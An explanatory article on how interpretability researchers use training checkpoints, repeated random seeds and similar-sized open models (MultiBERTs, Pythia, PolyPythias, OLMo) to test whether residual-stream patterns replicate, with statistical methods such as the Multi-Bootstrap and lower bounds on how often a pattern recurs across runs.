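# Checkpoints, random seeds and equal-size models as controls for findings in the transformer residual stream

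## What a second checkpoint, seed or model can show about a residual-stream pattern

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token or a missing one. For each token position, the network holds a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models search the residual stream for patterns, such as a coordinate that is always unusually large or a direction that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

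Researchers usually find a residual-stream pattern in one set of weights. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the artifact, one particular trained network, from the procedure behind it, which includes the architecture, training data, initialization scheme and loss function. From a single artifact, a researcher can't tell whether the pattern would come back if someone ran the procedure again, when in training it arose, or whether the untrained network already had it. To find out, the researcher can examine earlier checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), another run of the same procedure with a different seed, or an open model of about the same size that another group trained. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, here both the initial weights and the order of the data.

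### The stream and its update rule

A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward layer, which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the residual stream as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Write x(ℓ, t) for the vector at token position t after block ℓ. Then

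x(ℓ, t) = x(ℓ − 1, t) + a(ℓ, t) + m(ℓ, t)

where a(ℓ, t) is the output of the attention layer and m(ℓ, t) the output of the feedforward layer. The starting vector x(0, t) is the embedding, which the model looks up for the token itself (GPT-2 and BERT also add a vector for its position). After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding or readout converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

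A model's width is the number of entries in the vector, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Pythia-160M, part of a suite of models by the research group EleutherAI, has 12 blocks and a width of 768. It produces 13 vectors per token, counting the embedding, so a text of 2,048 tokens yields about 20 million numbers. Some of these will look peculiar whatever the model has learned. Because blocks only add to the stream, what one block writes stays there unless a later block cancels it. Neighbouring layers therefore share much of their content, and a pattern that appears in eight layers of one model does not amount to eight independent pieces of evidence.

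The update rule varies between model families. In Pythia, the attention and feedforward layers of a block both take x(ℓ − 1, t) as input, while in GPT-2 the feedforward layer takes the sum that already includes the attention output. BERT normalizes the whole sum after each addition, so its stream is not a plain running total. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), normalizes each layer's output before adding it, giving x + Norm(f(x)). Ai2's newer Olmicro models also normalize the layer's input, giving x + Norm(f(Norm(x))), according to *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the technical report. These differences can change how fast the vector grows with depth, so they may fully explain why two families disagree on that statistic.

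### What counts as a finding

The simplest kind of finding concerns one coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. They counted any value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier and found 20 to 60 coordinates with such values in a typical layer.

Other findings concern a direction, a weighted combination of coordinates. Researchers often find one by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the vectors. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to test whether the stream encodes whether the subject is singular or plural in prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". A finding can also be a geometric statistic that summarizes a whole set of vectors, such as the average angle between them or the number of directions that account for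 most of their variance.

Dictionary features need a little more machinery. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the F dictionary directions, called features, and nearly all the z's are zero for any given token. A researcher labels a feature by reading the texts on which its z is large. The SAE also has its own training seed, and He and colleagues note that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features. If a feature seems to be missing from a second model, the cause may therefore be the SAE rather than the model. To check for this, a researcher can train two SAEs with different seeds on the first model and see whether both learn the feature.

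### Four explanations and what each predicts

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A pattern could depend on any of these or on the point in training, and a second checkpoint, seed or model varies these four factors in different combinations. The table lists four explanations for a pattern. A universal pattern appears in all comparable trained models, a seed-specific one only in some runs, a stage-bound one only during part of training, and an architectural one already at step 0, before any training.

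| Explanation | Step 0 | Across checkpoints | Across same-recipe runs | Across model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Absent | Appears and lasts to the end | In every run | In every comparable trained model |
| Seed-specific | Usually absent; otherwise only in some initial draws | Any course | In some runs only | In some models, with no link to their design |
| Stage-bound | Absent | Appears, then fades | In every run, over a similar stretch | At a matching stage, but often not in the final weights |
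| Architectural | Present | Present from the start; training may strengthen or erase it | In every run, including at its step 0 | Wherever the families share the responsible component |

The rows can combine. For example, a pattern might arise in four runs out of ten and fade in all four. It is also common for every run of one recipe to have the pattern while another family lacks it, a result that fits no row. The cause then lies somewhere in the recipe, and equal size does little to narrow it down. He and colleagues point out that OLMo-2-7B, for example, differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer (the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens) and training recipe. A pattern found in both families holds despite all these differences, but if one family lacks the pattern, any of the differences could be the reason.

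An untrained network still passes along information about its input, so a probe can beat chance even at step 0. He and colleagues therefore compared their probes with one fitted at step 0, one fitted to the prompt tokens alone and one fitted to random numbers. It is more useful to measure how far the trained model exceeds these baselines than just whether a probe beats chance at step 0. Checking step 0 in more than one seed also helps, because a single random draw can produce an odd coordinate by luck.

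### An invented pattern taken through the table

Suppose a researcher finds that, in the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M, coordinate 212 after block 6 is about fifteen times as large as a typical coordinate whenever the current token is a digit. The numbers here and below are made up.

At step 0 the ratio on the same texts is close to 1, which counts against an architectural explanation. The ratio stays near 1 up to step 512, reaches 6 at step 1,000 and settles around 15 from step 3,000 until the end of training. The pattern is therefore not temporary, at least over the training this model received. If it had peaked at step 4,000 and disappeared by step 20,000, a study of only the final weights would have missed it.

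Nine further runs differ only in seed. Coordinate 212 is ordinary in all nine, but in seven of them another single coordinate responds to digits in the same way, and it is a different coordinate each time. This is roughly what one should expect if the choice of coordinate is arbitrary, since a second run would then have a 1 in 768 chance of using the same one. Some coordinate therefore responds to digits in eight of the ten runs, counting the original, though a researcher who checked only coordinate 212 would call the pattern seed-specific. The next section covers how many runs a claim about the recipe requires.

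Five GPT-2 runs of similar size show nothing comparable. They used a different corpus and a different tokenizer, which may split long numbers differently, so this negative result is largely inconclusive. The researcher can say that most runs of the Pythia-160M recipe acquire a digit-sensitive outlier coordinate soon after step 512, and that its index varies from run to run. This claim is much narrower than "language models have a digit coordinate", but broader than a comparison of coordinate 212 alone would have supported.

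### When two models have the same finding

The conclusion in that example depended on what counted as the same pattern. A researcher has to define this before running the comparison, because otherwise it is too easy to keep loosening the definition until the second model meets it.

Trott offers a vocabulary for the choice, in the form of five axes along which components of two models may correspond:

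- Functional: they do the same thing, wherever they are.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Developmental: they appear at the same point in training.
- Relational: they stand in the same relation to other components, for instance one layer after a component of another kind.
- Configurational: they occupy the same region of weight space or activation space.

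Trott mainly has attention heads in mind (the units that make up an attention layer) but says the scheme could apply to any model component. In the residual stream, two models agree on the functional axis if each has a direction or coordinate that responds to the same inputs. Requiring the same coordinates in both models is a strict version of the configurational axis. Trott considers functional agreement the minimum standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one, and says agreement on the other axes adds confidence.

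In practice, a pattern can replicate better on one axis than on another. Trott studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. At 16 checkpoints, Trott measured the average share of attention that each head directs one token back over English stories. In all four sizes, such heads emerged around step 1,000, or after roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and curves for different sizes reached 0.95. But in the 14M model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. So a claim about when these heads form carries over between seeds much better than a claim about where they form. Trott identified the heads by their attention pattern and did not test the functional axis, which Trott considers essential, so the results don't show what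 the heads contribute to predictions.

Training steps are not comparable between suites. A Pythia step covers 2,097,152 tokens, while a step in the MultiBERTs, a set of repeated BERT runs, covers 256 sequences of 512 tokens, a sixteenth as many. So step 20,000 of a MultiBERTs run matches about step 1,250 of a Pythia run in tokens processed, though BERT learns to fill in hidden tokens rather than to continue a text.

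The date at which a pattern appears in training also depends on how it is measured. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", He and colleagues took the final hidden state of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 and decoded it with two readouts. The state favoured "is" with the readout from that same checkpoint, but "are" with the readout from the end of training. Dating grammatical number by the model's output will therefore give a later date than probing the stream. Two models could seem to develop the same pattern at different times merely because their readouts developed at different speeds.

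### Rotation and native axes

Whether two streams can agree coordinate by coordinate depends on a symmetry of the architecture. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and returns its output through another. Rotating the stream, and all those matrices to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A rotation is a change of coordinates that keeps all distances and angles. For example, it can turn the vector (3, 4) into (5, 0). The length is 5 either way, but the largest entry has changed from 4 to 5 and one entry is now 0.

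Rotating the residual stream's coordinates leaves some measures unchanged, including the lengths of vectors, the angles and distances between them, the share of variance in the leading directions and, in principle, the accuracy of a linear probe. Other measures depend on the native axes, the coordinates in which the model's stream is stored. Examples are which coordinate is largest, how many values exceed 6, and whether a given coordinate responds to digits. Two seeds may learn the same geometry in coordinates that are rotated relative to each other, and then they will match on the first kind of measure but not the second. This is less of a problem for checkpoints of a single run, because each starts from the weights of the one before and inherits its axes. A later section gives the formulas for comparing two streams.

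The outlier coordinates show that the native axes are meaningful despite the symmetry. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured the stream's kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and should be about 3 if features lie in random directions. The measured values were far higher, but they fell almost exactly to 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations, so the heavy tails were specific to the native axes.

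The same authors then trained models with random rotations built in wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their streams was close to 3, so a transformer does not need outliers on its native axes to work. The authors found little evidence that normalization or rounding error causes the outliers. They suspect Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the update of each weight separately, which makes training depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored, but they do not consider the question settled.

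If Adam causes outlier coordinates, they could appear in every public model even if the architecture plays no part. The MultiBERTs and Pythia were both trained with Adam. Adding a third and fourth family trained the same way would make the pattern look more universal without helping to identify its cause. It took an altered training run to separate the optimizer's effect from the architecture's.

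### Public suites for these comparisons

Trott considers the objection that seeds and checkpoints are not available for most models, which would make generalization too hard to study. Trott largely accepts this, and adds that the existing models are not a representative sample because research and commercial interests decided which ones got built. But the difficulty does not make the question unimportant, and some suites are available. Studies also don't all need to cover every axis; for example, someone interested in layer position can manage without checkpoints.

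That seems right as a matter of method, but it doesn't show that the results hold for larger models. The suites with repeated seeds in the table below stop at 410 million parameters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) mentions ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that another group trained, but the checkpoints are not public. Checkpoints without repeated seeds have become easier to get. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released six models of up to 375 billion parameters with intermediate checkpoints, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

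| Suite | Sizes | Runs | Checkpoints | Corpus and tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-base (12 layers, width 768) | 25 seeds | 25 final; 28 more for each of 5 runs | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia; BERT's uncased tokenizer |
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124M, 355M | 5 seeds per size | About 600 per run | OpenWebText; GPT-2 tokenizer |
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B | 1 per size on each of two corpora | 154 per run | The Pile, full or deduplicated; GPT-NeoX tokenizer |
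| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 9 new seeds per size | 154 per run | The Pile, full; GPT-NeoX tokenizer |
| OLMo (first version) | 1B, 7B | No seed series | Over 500 per model | Dolma; vocabulary of 50,304 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1B | No seed series | 37 from early training, besides later ones | OLMo-mix-1124, then Dolmino-mix-1124; not Pythia's tokenizer |
| Olmicro | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | One recipe, five sizes | 1,707 in all | Open corpus of about 6 trillion tokens |

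Pythia has the most useful checkpoint schedule for studying early training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved each model before training (step 0), at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then at every 1,000th step up to 143,000. Each run has 154 checkpoints over about 300 billion tokens. All sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so comparing two sizes does not independently test the influence of the data. A second set of Pythia models, trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, allows a weak test of that influence.

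PolyPythias adds seeds that Pythia lacks for its smaller models and keeps the same checkpoint schedule. Changing the seed changes the training sequences themselves as well as the order of the documents, because the training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. Some additional runs vary the weight seed and the data seed separately.

The MultiBERTs are more useful for comparing seeds than for studying early training. Sellam and colleagues saved checkpoints every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and every 100,000 after that. By step 20,000, a run has processed about 2.6 billion tokens, and in Pythia, Trott's previous-token heads emerge before that point. A researcher who needs an untrained BERT can generate one from the published initialization (random values with a standard deviation of 0.02).

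Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) released five small and five medium GPT-2 models, trained with different seeds on OpenWebText (Stanford CRFM, *Download Models*). The project saved a checkpoint every 10 steps for the first 100 steps, according to its code page, so these runs are a good second source for patterns that appear very early in the training of a next-token predictor.

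Ai2's models are the main open alternative to Pythia at 1 billion parameters and above. Ai2's *Open Language Model* describes the first version, which has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The OLMo 2 model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, lists the corpora, and a separate release provides checkpoints from the beginning of training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used all 37 of these early checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. That is nearly the same number of tokens per step as in Pythia, so the two can be compared step for step. Ai2 also lists different random seeds for the second training stage of its 13B model, but those runs all continue from the same first-stage weights, so they can't show whether patterns that formed earlier depend on the seed.

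Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced larger models, at 7B and 32B, in November 2025. The Olmo 3 checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) skip from step 0 to step 1,000. In Pythia, the readout reorganization that He and colleagues describe peaks between steps 512 and about 1,600, so checkpoints that far apart can miss the start of a transition.

The newest release is Olmicro, from 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models, with five sizes, one recipe and checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of training. But 80 percent of its layers are recurrent, which means they carry information forward in a state of fixed size instead of attending to earlier tokens directly. Every layer still adds to a residual stream. A pattern found in both Pythia and Olmicro would therefore hold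 across a large change of architecture. If a pattern in Pythia is missing from Olmicro, it might depend on attention, the data, or anything else that changed between 2023 and 2026.

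## Twenty-five BERT models: how many runs a claim needs

Much of the early research on how language models work internally studied BERT, and most of it used the same public set of weights. Sellam and colleagues trained the model 25 more times. The resulting models, called MultiBERTs, share the same architecture (BERT-base, about 110 million parameters), corpus and hyperparameters, and each was trained for two million steps. The seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, so a researcher can't tell which of the two caused a difference between runs. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, which partly explains why few groups had repeated the training.

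Sellam and colleagues released intermediate checkpoints for five runs, seeds 0 to 4. The Hugging Face model card *MultiBERTs, Intermediate Checkpoint* describes a copy of seed 0 before training, so a step-0 control can use a run's actual starting weights instead of a new random initialization.

### What one public BERT could not settle

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues found two coordinates in the public BERT, 308 and 381, with unusually large normalization parameters throughout the network. Setting those parameters to zero cut the model's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5 to 58.4 percent. Removing two random coordinates did not change the accuracy.

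The MultiBERTs run with seed 1 also had two outlier coordinates, but at every checkpoint they were 218 and 674. The training recipe therefore does not fix the outliers at 308 and 381. It might consistently produce a pair of them, but two runs are weak evidence, and in the seed 1 run only removing 218 did much damage by itself.

The public BERT is also not quite equivalent to a 26th run of the same training procedure. Its scores mostly fall within the range of the 25 new models, but it scores higher than all of them on one benchmark and lower than all of them on another. Sellam and colleagues suspect both chance and small differences in training, such as the number of steps and the length of the text sequences.

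### The Multi-Bootstrap

To generalize from runs to a recipe, Sellam and colleagues estimate θ, the average of a measurement over all the runs that the recipe could produce. The estimate is the average over the available runs and test items. It can be off because other seeds would have produced other models, and because other test items would have produced other scores. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, imitates both kinds of luck by resampling the data:

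1. Make a table with one row per test item and one column per run.
2. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs occur twice and others not at all.
3. Draw rows in the same way, using the same rows for every run.
4. Compute the statistic for each drawn column and average over the columns.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (the paper's case study used 1,000 repetitions). The middle 95 percent of the results is an approximate 95% interval for θ.

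A tiny invented example has three runs and four texts, with a 1 wherever the pattern appears:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Text 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Text 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Eight of the twelve cells contain a 1, so the estimate is 0.67. One resample might draw runs B, C and C and texts 1, 1, 2 and 4. Run B scores 1 on all of these texts and run C scores 0, which gives 4/12, or 0.33. Another might draw runs A, A and B and texts 1, 2, 3 and 3, which gives 10/12, or 0.83. Three runs are far too few for a trustworthy interval, but the example shows why the interval is wide when runs disagree.

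Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for large numbers of runs and items when the statistic is an average of per-item scores, such as the accuracy of a fixed probe or the mean length of the residual-stream vector. They expect it to work for some other statistics too. It is a poor choice for the largest activation in a corpus, because no resample can contain a larger value than the original sample.

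### Paired and unpaired comparisons

Many questions are about the difference between two sets of models. In a paired design, each model in one set comes from the same pretraining run as a model in the other. The researcher draws the same runs and test items for both sets and computes the difference each time, so effects specific to a run largely cancel out. In an unpaired design, the two sets come from separate runs. The researcher draws runs independently for each set but uses the same test items for both, and the interval is usually wider.

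The paper's case study, on gender bias in coreference (working out who a pronoun refers to), uses both designs. Sellam and colleagues froze BERT's weights, trained a small classifier on its output vectors, and tested the classifier on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender preference for each occupation and the actual share of women and men in it. Accuracy hardly varied between the 25 runs, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a study of a single run could have reported a score anywhere in that range.

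They then continued the training of each model for 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. This comparison is paired. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a difference of 0.162 with a p-value of 0.001. (The p-value here is the share of resamples in which the difference had the wrong sign.)

Next, they trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start, which required an unpaired comparison with the models that had only the extra 50,000 steps. The score was 0.192 for the new models and 0.256 for the others, with a p-value of 0.132. The evidence would have looked much stronger if they had ignored the variation from either seeds or occupations. The p-value dropped to 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, and to 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations.

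Two checkpoints of the same run also form a pair, which helps answer questions about training. With only five runs, Sellam and colleagues showed that MNLI accuracy rose from 0.837 at one million steps to 0.844 at two million (p < 0.001). The two sets of resampled scores overlapped heavily, but within nearly every resample the score was higher at two million steps.

### When every run shows the pattern

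The bootstrap fails when a pattern is either present or absent in a run and every available run has it, which happens often in interpretability research. With five such runs, every resample also shows the pattern in all five, so the interval for the proportion of runs with the pattern is 1 to 1. This would suggest that five runs are enough to be certain about all future runs.

A direct calculation does better. Let p be the share of the recipe's runs that have the pattern. If the runs are independent, the chance that all k of k have it is p^k. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is just 5 percent:

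p^k = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/k)

| Runs, all with the pattern | 95% lower bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.89 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

So finding the pattern in five out of five runs supports little more than the claim that over half of all runs have it. If a tenth of all runs lacked the pattern, five out of five would still show it 59 percent of the time, and 25 out of 25 would show it about 7 percent of the time. Exceptions lower the bound quickly, to about 0.82 when 24 out of 25 runs have the pattern.

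The run in which a researcher discovered a pattern should not count, because the researcher chose the pattern for appearing in that run. The invented digit coordinate in the previous section occurred in the original Pythia run and in seven of nine further runs. Seven of nine gives a lower bound of about 0.45 on the share of runs with the coordinate. That is below half, so the nine new runs do not establish that most runs have it, although that is still the best guess.

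### Why more text cannot replace more runs

It is cheap to run a model on another million tokens and expensive to train another model, so it is tempting to make up for a lack of runs with more text. Ignoring a smaller term, the squared standard error of the estimate is

σ_s²/n_s + σ_x²/n_x

where n_s is the number of runs, n_x the number of items, and σ_s and σ_x the standard deviations due to seeds and items. More text only shrinks the second term. Suppose σ_s is 0.10 and σ_x is 0.50. Five runs and 1,000 items give a standard error of about 0.047. With a million items it is still 0.045, whereas 25 runs and the original 1,000 items bring it down to 0.025. With a single run, the researcher cannot even estimate σ_s.

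Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting observations as independent when they are not. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a million measurements from one simulation as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The remedy is to summarize each run by one number and calculate the uncertainty across runs. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds and considers 30 comfortable.

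Extra checkpoints don't count as extra runs either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses the training run as its unit of replication and treats checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. Checkpoints from a single run can't show how training varies between runs. According to *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), the average weight at first fell in two of the five MultiBERTs trajectories and rose in the other three, before all five reached about the same value. The training loss fell at roughly the same rate in all five, so it didn't reveal this difference.

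Single runs remain common because training is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models benefit from training on artificial data before real text, and its main experiments use one run per configuration. A check with three seeds found a stable gain of 1.7 to 1.9 points in average benchmark performance. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a small loss or a gain.

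### When linguistic subspaces form

The intermediate checkpoints let researchers see when information appears in the hidden states, and whether it appears at the same time in different runs. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) studied this for nine tasks, including parts of speech, named entities, topic and sentiment. The first trained checkpoint in the original release, at step 20,000, was too late because the information for many tasks was already close to its final level. The group therefore restarted all five runs from their step-0 weights, on a similar public corpus, and saved much earlier checkpoints. Hugging Face hosts these as EarlyBERTs, with 31 checkpoints per run from step 10 to step 40,000.

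For each task and checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe to a weighted average of the vectors from all layers, with the weights learned during fitting. The probe's matrix has one column of 768 numbers per class. The columns span a subspace of the model's hidden space, which the authors take to be where the task's information is easiest to read.

They measured the amount of information by codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who has only the texts and the model's vectors:

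L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y | x)] + KL(β ‖ γ)

The first term is the code length of the labels given the probe's predictions, averaged over the distribution β of the probe's weights. The second is the code length of the probe itself, measured as the distance of β from a default distribution γ that gives higher probability to weights near zero. A short code means that a simple probe can predict the labels accurately. L is divided by its value for the same run at step 0 because accuracy alone is misleading. On parts of speech and coreference, probes on the untrained networks already scored above 60 percent on F1, which combines precision and recall.

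Probe scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the first 0.5 percent of training. Scores for parts of speech and topic passed 90 percent of their final values in that period, while those for syntactic dependencies and coreference took until about step 100,000. Codelength for parts of speech kept improving after the score levelled off. The subspaces kept moving too, by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next during the steep phase and by 5 to 20 degrees at the end, when the checkpoints were many more steps apart.

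Related tasks, such as parts of speech and dependencies, had overlapping subspaces even at step 0. The overlap grew until somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000, then weakened. A study of the final weights alone would therefore underestimate how much the overlap had grown during training.

Probe scores and the depth at which the probes found the information were similar across the five runs, but the subspaces were not. At the same step, the subspaces for one task in two different runs were more than 80 degrees apart, while two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically about 88 degrees apart. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that runs can represent the same information in substantially different ways. However, they measured the angles in each model's native axes, so a rotation between two runs would produce large angles even if the geometry were identical. They also found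 that subspaces from models with the same initial weights but slightly different data were only about 60 degrees apart, and infer that initialization matters more than small changes in data. But models with the same initial weights also share axes, which may account for much of this gap.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, allowed for such differences by training an invertible neural network to map sentence vectors from one MultiBERTs model onto those of another. They then measured the remaining distance between the mapped vectors and their targets. Across the 25 models, early layers matched better than late ones. The distance was about 0.02 in layers 1 to 6 and rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 in layers 7 to 12. Because the mapping can bend the space as well as rotate it, a good match does not imply that the distances and angles between sentence vectors are the same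 in both models.

### What BERT leaves out, and what later suites added

All of these results come from one size of model. BERT is also an encoder, so each position can draw on the text to its right as well as to its left. It was trained to fill in hidden tokens and to judge whether two passages belong together, and current generative models train on neither task. The steep phase between steps 1,000 and 10,000 is therefore a finding about BERT-base, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues call for tests on larger models that generate text. Their evidence is also correlational, as they note, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

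The studies from 2021 to 2023 are now mainly of interest for their methods. PolyPythias later added repeated seeds for next-token predictors of five sizes, and van der Wal and colleagues applied the same probing method to them. But PolyPythias has only ten runs per size, including the original Pythia model. If all ten show a pattern, the lower bound on the share of runs that would show it is 0.74, compared with 0.89 if all 25 MultiBERTs do.

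The range of sizes matters because agreement between runs can depend on model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of runs with different seeds throughout training. The predictions first converged sharply and then diverged. Later in training, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the smaller models' predictions never did.

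## Fifty Pythia runs: what changes when only the seed changes

The fifty PolyPythias runs cover five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At each size, van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs to the original Pythia run, and all ten were supposed to differ only in seed. The paper calls the original run seed 0, although their model card gives its actual seed as 1234. Later checks found that, for some of the released models, the label does not match what the run varied.

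### Same documents, different sequences

A new seed changes the training sequences themselves because of how the software packs documents. It joins the shuffled documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. (The model reads 2,048 of them at a time, and the extra token is the last one it has to predict.) A toy example shows the effect. Suppose that sequences are four tokens long and that documents A, B and C have three, five and four tokens:

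- Order A, B, C gives A1 A2 A3 B1, then B2 B3 B4 B5, then C1 C2 C3 C4.
- Order B, C, A gives B1 B2 B3 B4, then B5 C1 C2 C3, then C4 A1 A2 A3.

In the first order, B5 comes at the end of a stretch of document B, while in the second it opens a sequence and has no context. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order".

A pattern that appears in all ten runs persists despite changes in the initial weights, the document order and the contexts in which each token appeared during training. If a pattern appears in only some runs, any of these changes could be the reason.

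### Similar scores, different answers

van der Wal and colleagues first compared the runs on multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy at a given size was generally consistent across seeds, and larger models did better on the tasks where any model beat chance. The individual answers agreed much less. The authors measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Agreement with seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

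The authors suspect that the early peak arose because all the models started out with the same wrong default answers, so it probably doesn't mean that they had learned the same thing. The later value is more informative because it shows that two runs can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on many questions. Equal benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that two runs have similar residual streams.

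### Seven tasks and three measures

The study probed internal representations using the method of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues on seven tasks: coreference, syntactic dependencies, named entities, parts of speech, semantic tags, sentiment and topic. It tracked each probe's F1 score, its codelength divided by the codelength at step 0, and the angle between its subspaces at successive checkpoints, which measures how fast the representation was changing.

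Scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. After that they were stable on most tasks, except in the smallest models. The codelength ratio followed the same course. For syntactic tasks it ended at similar values in all five sizes, but for semantic tasks such as named entities and sentiment, it ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the 160M and 410M models (lower is better). The angles rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000 and then fell to around 20 degrees by the end of training. They roughly followed the learning rate, so the size of the training updates may partly explain these changes.

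The trajectories were very similar across sizes. For each measure, the values for all tasks and checkpoints were correlated between each pair of sizes, and the correlations were averaged over seeds and pairs of sizes. The average correlation was 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the angles.

These correlations ignore differences in level, so a small model can score lower throughout and still correlate almost perfectly with a large one. Some of the correlation also arises because the lists mix easy and hard tasks, and the same tasks are easy at every size. The result still supports using small models to predict when probe scores will rise in models up to 410M, but it gives little evidence about whether small models arrange the information in the same way as larger ones.

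The same limit applies to the comparison across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that token representations remain similar across seeds, but they compared only scores, codelengths and rates of change. They measured angles between checkpoints of the same run, not between runs, so two runs could have the same curves while encoding information in quite different directions. The probes also average over layers, so they could miss the same information shifting from one layer to another.

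### Two phases, with blurry boundaries

The authors use these curves to distinguish an initial learning phase, from about step 1,000 to 10,000 (2 to 21 billion tokens), and a "critical" phase, from about step 10,000 to 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens).

The first phase is well supported because nearly all the probe curves rise within it. The evidence for the second is less clear. The paper's discussion places most improvements in the critical phase, but the paragraph that explains this gives the range as steps 1,000 to 10,000. The probe scores had mostly levelled off by then, and benchmark accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 for every model size except 410M. For a residual-stream study, citing the particular curve is safer than citing the phase by name.

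van der Wal and colleagues also note that the phases occur at the same time as in BERT. This is true in steps but not in tokens. At the MultiBERTs' smaller batch size, the steep stretch from step 1,000 to 10,000 corresponds to only 0.13 to 1.3 billion tokens, so the two families agree on the number of weight updates and disagree widely on the amount of text.

### Two 410M runs that went wrong

Only two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size on any of the four tasks where all models beat chance. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

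A third method identified the same two outlier runs. For every checkpoint, the authors computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats a run as moving through a small number of hidden states and infers each checkpoint's state from the statistics. The model had five states, numbered 0 to 4, and the authors call a run's path through them a training map. Nearly all runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered state 2 too early, never made the normal transition to state 3, and later jumped back to earlier states. The spread of their weight matrices' singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions) first grew and then collapsed, and accuracy fell sharply at the same time.

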